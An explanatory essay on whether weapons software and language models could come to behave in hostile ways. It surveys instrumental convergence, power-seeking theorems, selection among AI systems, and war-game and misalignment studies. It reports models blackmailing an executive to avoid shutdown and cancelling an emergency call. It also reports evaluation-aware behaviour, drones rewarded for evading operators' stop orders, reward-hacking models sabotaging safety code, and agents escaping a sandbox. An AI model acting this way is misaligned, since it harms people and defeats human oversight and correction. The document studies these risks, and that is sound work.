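Engineers normally finish training a weapon's software before the weapon flies, so if the enemy shoots down one drone, the software in the next does not become more likely to target the gunner. To seek revenge, the software would have to record who fired and assign a higher value to harming that person. Software that only recognises objects, tracks them and steers the weapon does neither. However, future weapons may contain more general software that makes plans, and the Pentagon's Maven system has already used a language model to rank targets. Whether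 such systems could acquire hostile motives depends on how a machine could come to have a motive.

### Feeling, conduct and harm

Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance. If it hated the people inside, it would feel hostility. If it felt nothing, but its software had calculated that destroying ambulances keeps wounded soldiers from returning to the front, it would be acting as a hostile agent would. If it had mistaken the ambulance for an ammunition truck, it would have caused harm without feeling hostility or acting as a hostile agent would.

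The people in the ambulance die in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A better recogniser would prevent the mistake but make the calculating drone more dangerous. Feelings are much harder to test for than conduct. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that reasoning is a form of computation, concedes that this theory has never explained subjective experience. Most arguments about hostile machines do not depend on whether a machine has feelings, because they concern what it would do.

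### The argument from evolution

The best-known reason for expecting no hostility is that machines have no evolutionary past. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that we tend to associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors to achieve it, and suggest that we might associate intelligence with cooperation if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males,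 which are presumably no cleverer, often fight for dominance.

The biological premise is well supported. Cats have at least partly separate circuits for rage and hunting, which suggests that aggression needs its own machinery. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) makes the same point with pandas, which descend from predators and have lost much of their ferocity without becoming less intelligent than other bears. An engineer is unlikely to build this machinery by accident while teaching software to recognise tanks. This is a good reason to doubt that a weapon would feel rage.

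It is weaker as a prediction about conduct, because natural selection may not be the only process that can produce dominance-seeking behaviour, just as it is not the only one that can produce flight. Pinker also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and thought they had plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since been much faster, which weakens this reassurance. Zador and LeCun, however, thought that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war under human command.

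### Means that serve almost any end

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued against this kind of optimism in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death.

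In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, called *instrumental goals*, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, because these increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. An agent that pursued them at our expense would act as a hostile agent would, and its conduct would resemble human predatory aggression more than rage. It could also cause harm as a side effect, for example by using electricity that a hospital needed.

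Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this reasoning a mathematical form. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, an agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state carries a reward. An *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it in a state $s$ by averaging over many possible reward functions $R$:

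$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The lower $\gamma$ is, between 0 and 1, the less later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction converts the remaining total into an average reward per step.

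For example, a robot might either let its operator switch it off or stay on and settle permanently in one of three places. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to "off" and the three places, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximises only its long-run average reward does better by staying on. With $k$ places besides "off", staying on is better in $k/(k+1)$ of the arrangements.

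Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for much more complicated worlds. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set under most arrangements of the rewards. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost loses access to thousands of possible futures, so avoiding the ghost is optimal under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score.

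The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the agent's policy is optimal and that the agent can observe the complete state of the world. The result about shutdown concerns average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" refers to the possible arrangements of rewards, which may be very different from the ones engineers choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. They also say they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking policy would take power from others.

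A weapon's reward strongly affects whether the rule about shutdown applies to it. An attack drone that explodes on impact is one of the exceptions, because it earns its reward by destroying itself and survival is useful to it only until the strike. A sentry robot rewarded for every day it guards a base is much closer to the theorem's typical case.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its result depends instead on whether changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. If most of those outcomes require the agent to keep running, most settings will produce an agent that keeps running. The result applies even to some agents that choose the best of a few random plans.

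Turner has become more cautious about what the original theorem implies. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for AI safety work and says the paper relies heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained system pursues reward. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting the network. A racing drone's policy receives no reward during a race and computes motor commands from the current situation. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about the technical problem of giving AI the right goals and attributed most of the remaining danger to people misusing AI.

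### From useful to pursued

An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even an agent that pursues some power may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorem nor the leading informal arguments establish that it would.

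The gap is real, but a weapon could be dangerous without seeking world domination, for example by ignoring a single order to break off an attack. The bank analogy is also less comforting for weapons, because Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, and a drone's software may have no such values. He expects advanced systems to understand morality much as current language models do, and reports that GPT-4o, an older model, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act, and a drone with only an image recogniser can't consider the question.

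ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* summarises a different reply from Pinker, that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. But a homing missile is such a system in a small way, and sophisticated societies build thousands of them. This is fairly safe because a missile can do very little except fly and explode, and operates for only a few minutes. Giving a weapon more abilities and a longer mission would remove some of that protection.

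The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. His essay *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and protect the creature itself, from the narrow targets that people give to software. A language model with no request to answer does nothing. This describes a chatbot well, but it describes agents that work on a task for days less completely. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cited this as self-preservation without malice. The break-in required no malice, but the agents may have been pursuing their task in an unauthorised way rather than preserving themselves.

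### What a machine could learn from human writing

Language models are indirectly connected to our evolutionary past, because they learn from what people write. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, and human writing is full of threats, feuds and revenge. If 30 per cent of stories about a humiliated man continue with his revenge, a model that predicts such stories well must give revenge a probability of about 30 per cent. Developers then train the model further to make some kinds of output less likely, but it may still have learned the pattern.

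This argument doesn't assume that the model has feelings, and it avoids Pinker's objection, since a model can learn what aggressive people write and do without having evolved aggression. Boudry answers that such a model shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. He argues that deception in nature serves an interest, because a moth with misleading markings is more likely to pass on its genes, whereas a language model has no such stake in deceiving anyone. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that the model has a selfish motive, but it doesn't make the conduct safe, as Boudry admits when he calls the appearance of deception "worrying enough". If a model that controls a weapon imitates a vengeful soldier, it can do the same harm without having the soldier's motive.

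A language model that imitates revenge from stories in its training data can hurt people only if its output influences an action. A model that drafts reports could cause harm only through people who act on them, while one that gives orders to drones could cause it directly. An image recogniser trained on labelled pictures is not trained on stories, so it is very unlikely to learn a pattern of revenge this way.

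But it could inherit other consequences of human emotion. In the earlier example, fear lowered a soldier's threshold for firing from 90 to 45 per cent. A weapon trained to copy soldiers' past decisions to shoot could learn the lower threshold, and would then fire as readily as a frightened soldier without feeling fear. Biased labels could have a similar effect. If the people labelling the pictures mistook tools for guns more often when the men in them wore traditional dress, the recogniser would learn to make the same mistake and would cause harm without feeling hostility or acting as a hostile agent would.

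### Selection among AI systems

Machines may also evolve by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for it: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three as companies and armies compete, and that selection usually favours selfishness. He imagines one company that gives its AI the rule "don't break the law" and another that uses "don't get caught breaking the law". The second company's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and others will copy it. AI systems could also evolve much faster than humans, passing through many generations in minutes.

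"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, an AI that puts many people out of work has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is. If the argument is right, successful systems will increasingly act as selfish agents would, but it doesn't follow that they would enjoy it or feel anger.

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, which Boudry wrote with another philosopher, Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and killed or refused to breed those that bit people, which produced the opposite of selfishness. At present people likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and they have good reasons to reject disobedient ones. Engineers also plan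 many of the changes to AI systems and borrow ideas from rival systems, whereas natural selection relies on small random mutations.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that users copy a rule-breaking system $w$ times as often as an obedient one because it gets better results, but detect and discard a share $d$ of the rule-breakers in each generation. Rule-breaking spreads only if

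$$w(1-d) > 1$$

If $w$ is 1.1 and nobody checks, rule-breakers grow from 1 per cent of all systems to half of them in about 48 generations. If people catch and discard more than about 9 per cent of the rule-breakers in each generation, the rule-breakers die out. So even if Hendrycks is right about competition, he could still be wrong about the outcome if people check for rule-breakers and are willing to discard profitable systems.

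An intelligent system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to want this, so deliberate deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply about deliberate deception, but selection could also favour misconduct that happens to be hard to see, just as the markings of Boudry's moth deceive others without the moth knowing it. Such misconduct would still have to go unnoticed through many generations of testing, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

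The danger would be much greater if AI systems began to reproduce without human control, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestic animals going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that this could lead to systems that resist being switched off. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute. An attack drone can't build another drone, so most weapons still fit the breeder scenario, with armies ordering the next model.

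### Weapons trained to destroy

Armies may not want docile weapons. Boudry and Friederich point out that if a military selected the most lethal AI systems, those systems would still be domesticated, because people would fully control their reproduction. They compare such systems to dogs bred to fight, which can be dangerous even to their owners. Selecting for lethality is the most direct way to produce hostile conduct in a weapon, since it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. For example, Lockheed Martin's engineers wanted the program they entered in simulated dogfights in 2020 to act as a hostile pilot would. They rewarded it for damaging its opponent, and one of its policies learned to shoot aggressively.

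Software trained this way can also learn something its designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes a system that earned rewards for leaving as few unwatered tomatoes as possible in view, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. It earned rewards for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. A weapon that earned points for every vehicle it recorded as destroyed might learn to attack wrecks, or parked cars that were easier to hit than tanks.

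Training a weapon to obey an order to stop can be especially difficult when it is rewarded for destruction. Suppose that a drone earns one point for destroying its target and succeeds in 80 per cent of attacks. When the operator cancels an attack, the drone earns nothing by obeying and an average of 0.8 points by carrying on. Training that includes cancelled attacks will therefore favour policies that ignore the operator.

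The designers could award points for obeying. Fewer than 0.8 points wouldn't be enough, but with more than 0.8 a cancelled attack would earn more than one the drone was allowed to finish. Training might then favour provoking cancellations, for example by diving at buses. The designers could instead deduct more than 0.8 points for disobedience. This would make obeying the better choice once an order arrived, but a drone that never received the order would avoid the penalty and could still earn its points. Training might then favour flying behind hills to lose the radio signal.

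In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that killed its operator for keeping it from scoring points and, after losing points for that, destroyed the communications tower. He later said that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story therefore isn't evidence of what any weapon has learned, but the incentive it describes is real. A policy can respond to that incentive only if its training includes the operator, the radio link and a way of interfering with them. Designers can leave these out of the simulator and put the stop command in a separate circuit that the learned policy doesn't control.

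Pinker thinks that deliberate mass destruction by robots would require an unlikely chain of events, in which an evil genius recruits loyal conspirators and keeps them secret. He may be right about a lone villain, but a government can recruit engineers openly and pay them from the defence budget. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker approves of the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". If a weapon's makers reward it for killing, they create the danger Wiener describes, so his view is not reassuring in that case.

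## How language models behave in war games and tests of harmful conduct

Language models could learn hostile conduct from the human writing in their training data. They don't steer weapons, but armed forces already use them to plan operations. They are also easier to study for signs of motive than most military software, because researchers can put a model in charge of an imaginary country, give it a reason to attack and read the justification it writes.

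### Claude and the Pentagon

According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), American defence agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the statement two days before the war against Iran began, so it cannot confirm what Claude did there. ARI relies on press reports, including one in the Washington Post, that Claude worked inside the Maven targeting system during the strikes. The more specific claim that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications also comes from the press.

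Amodei wrote the statement because of a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through both its contracts and safeguards in the models. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke a law that would force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Fortune quotes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's new wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit. Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026, according to an NBC News report that ARI cites.

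The refusal was mainly about reliability and had little to do with hostile motives. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were too unreliable to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it hadn't accepted.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, agrees about the reliability of language models but thinks the dispute was unnecessary. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to put language models into such weapons. A model that runs in a distant data centre can't control a weapon that has lost its radio link, and nobody has worked out how to test language models for this use. He worries more about senior commanders trusting AI advice too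 much. If he is right, a model with aggressive tendencies would do most of its harm through the plans it recommends, which war games test more directly than they test how a weapon behaves.

### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. In each game, one model played all eight nations. Every day, each nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and send messages to the others. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and starting point ten times, for a total of 150 games.

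All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now outdated, but one result still matters for the question of motive. The model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It mostly continues text in the way its training data makes likely, so its behaviour hints that some of the escalation came from what people have written about war. This evidence is limited because the other models differed from it in more than one way.

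No people played the game, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human players. The scoring also gives rare choices great weight. A nuclear strike adds 60 points to the escalation score, while opening peace negotiations subtracts 2. Offsetting one strike would take 30 such peace moves, or ten full days of them.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with simulated teams run by OpenAI's models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The experts and the models broadly agreed on what to do but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes this finding in stronger terms, calling the study's models "significantly more aggressive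 than human participants" and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to imitate differences between people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

If an aggressive aim had caused the escalation in these early games, we might expect the models to keep escalating after a small change in their instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran the peaceful starting scenario ten times under each condition. Asking the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. A similar request to balance objectives against risks cut it by 28 per cent.

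They also changed the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks an unlikely continuation. Lowering it from 1 to almost zero cut the score by 48 per cent. In a simplified case with two options, the odds at temperature $T$ are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities at a temperature of 1. An attack with a probability of 2 per cent at that setting would have one of only 0.04 per cent at a temperature of 0.5. Some of the escalation in these games may therefore have come from sampling: over hundreds of decisions, even an unlikely attack will eventually turn up.

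Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that users can make one small model less escalatory. The experiment's score didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing would have scored very well. Fewer than 50 words made the model less escalatory, so a similarly short text might also make it more escalatory.

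### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

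Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games that ended at a fixed turn, with the win going to the side that was ahead, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing an action with a more extreme one.

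The count of nuclear use is probably somewhat too high. Payne includes every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, but two of the higher steps, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", are only threats. An accident could also turn a "Nuclear Threat" into a strike, because "Limited Nuclear Use" is the next step up. Payne doesn't report a count without the two higher threats, but he mentions only three cases in which a side made one of them before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true figure may not be much lower.

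The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values. They also saw the result of every turn, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. Payne reports that no model made a concession and finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". It is less puzzling given that concessions normally lost territory and nobody on either side could die. The models also chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times. This action withdraws all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which many diplomats would call a concession.

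The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, each side read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would end the nation's independence, so "all options must be considered". The biography of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. A model that played a peacemaker would have been ignoring these instructions. Claude explained one of its aggressive moves by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

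Payne argues that the instructions can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the three models behaved differently under the same instructions. That is a good argument that training gave them different tendencies. His evidence about deadlines is weaker. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight games with deadlines, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. But those games also used different scenarios, including the two with the most alarming instructions, so the deadlines may not have caused the difference.

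The models' written reasons mostly concern credibility, territory and opportunities about to be lost, and they show little rage, so the conduct looks more like planned aggression than the reactive kind. However, the game had already made the models rivals for territory, so they didn't have to come up with the aim themselves.

### Different answers from the same model

Two other studies from 2026 tested some of the same models and got very different results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single move at the end of a crisis. The model advised a nuclear power whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. He ran each model 30 times in each combination of three situations and four languages, for a total of 3,240 runs across all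 models.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had specialists in international relations write 151 scenarios with no score or winner. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, eight language models had to recommend either no escalation or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

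GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Use or a strategic threat in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a fixed turn | Use or a strategic threat in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move, with a launch certain to win | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Use in under 2% of answers |

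Some of the difference comes from counting games in one study and answers in another. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 20 per cent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. That is still far below 100 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, shows the same contrast without this counting problem. It launched in 83 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. A tendency to do whatever the task rewards explains both results better than a settled wish to destroy an enemy.

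The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers about escalation, much more often than they recommended nuclear use. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat when a colleague asking the same question was advised to do something milder. Consistency doesn't necessarily make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

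The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. A quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues examined for China mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have reproduced what people write about each country's strategy, which may be what a user wants from an adviser.

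Touchent has the most striking evidence that the training text matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch nuclear weapons, it launched them in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. With the instructions kept in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concentrates more on their victims. This is plausible but unproven, because he couldn't inspect the training data, and five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition in any language.

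With no instruction about how to reason, Claude launched in 40 per cent of the English runs. When it was told to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent, although that instruction has nothing to do with war. Language also affected Gemini Pro 3.1. When it was already winning, it launched in 53 per cent of the English runs but in all of the French and Portuguese ones.

None of the studies by Touchent, Payne, or Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same tasks as the models. Payne compares his models with real leaders, who haven't used nuclear weapons since 1945, but real leaders aren't playing for points. People's answers to hypothetical questions can be much harsher than the historical record. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians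 if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. But Reid Pauly (2018) found that officials and officers in American war games during the Cold War were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. So the models might seem aggressive compared with the officials but fairly ordinary compared with the public.

On this evidence, the scoring and the instructions explain much of the escalation, and the literature the models learned from probably explains some of it. A general aggressive motive has the least support. But the models do differ. In the desperate version of Touchent's game, which can only be won by launching, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10 per cent of the English runs and GPT-5.2 in all of them. An army choosing a planning assistant should consider that difference even if neither model has any motive.

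### Malice learned from flawed code

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reports hostile statements from models that, unlike those in war games, had been given no reason to attack. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, which normally gives polite and harmless answers, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contain no mention of violence or AI.

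The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous acts to people who had only said they were bored. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with secure code, and also when they kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class.

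The last result suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character who would write such code. An analogy shows how this could happen. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, that a malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of all programs, and that an honest one leaves a flaw in 5 per cent by accident. After four flawed programs in a row, the odds that the programmer is malicious are

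$$\frac{1}{999} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^4 \approx 10$$

or about 91 per cent. If the user had asked for the flaws, an honest programmer would have written them too, so they would be no evidence of malice. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect by making the model continue text as a malicious character would.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside a model that they associated with morally dubious characters. The model's answers got worse when they strengthened the pattern and improved when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. In January 2026 Betley and colleagues published their results in *Nature*, reporting that some models gave misaligned answers as much as 50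 per cent of the time.

A model can also learn such conduct by cheating in training. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help with Anthropic's safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misconduct, although the model still cheated. This fits the experiment with the security class, since in both cases the model learned something different from the same act once the act no longer implied bad intentions.

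These experiments are the best evidence that a machine can learn hostile behaviour without anyone asking for it. They give an army reason to be careful when training a language model on its own material, because a narrow set of examples can change behaviour far outside the subject. They don't show that training on lawful targeting would make a model malicious, and the security class result gives some reason to think it wouldn't. A hostile answer to a question is also different from a sustained effort to hurt someone. The model trained on flawed code still gave harmless answers to most questions, which is not what one would expect from a settled intention to harm people.

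### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic tested conduct more directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by giving 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known test, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled, in at least some runs, the emergency call that would have saved him.

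When the researchers varied the model's reasons to act, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between its assigned goal and the firm's new direction could be enough to produce misconduct. Misconduct almost disappeared when neither was present. This would be expected if the models were pursuing an instrumental goal, since they harmed people who stood in the way and rarely did so otherwise. But the researchers had deliberately removed most harmless options and made the affair easy to notice, so a model trained on many thrillers might have behaved the same way by continuing the story.

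The models may also have noticed that the story was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it harder to judge whether newer models have improved. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never misbehaved in such scenarios, but also recognised tests more often. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more. The improvement was probably real, but smaller than the raw scores suggested.

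Tests that change one condition at a time can show what makes harmful conduct more likely, and whether it stops when the model no longer has anything to gain. They can't show whether a model feels hostility. The reasons a model writes down are useful but uncertain evidence of why it acted. In Touchent's English runs where Claude was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral words and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral reasoning may have prevented launches, or Claude may have produced the words to fit a choice it was already likely to make.

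OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in an incident that nobody had designed as a test of motive. The research organisation METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how an evaluation scored them, so they did harm without evident hostility.
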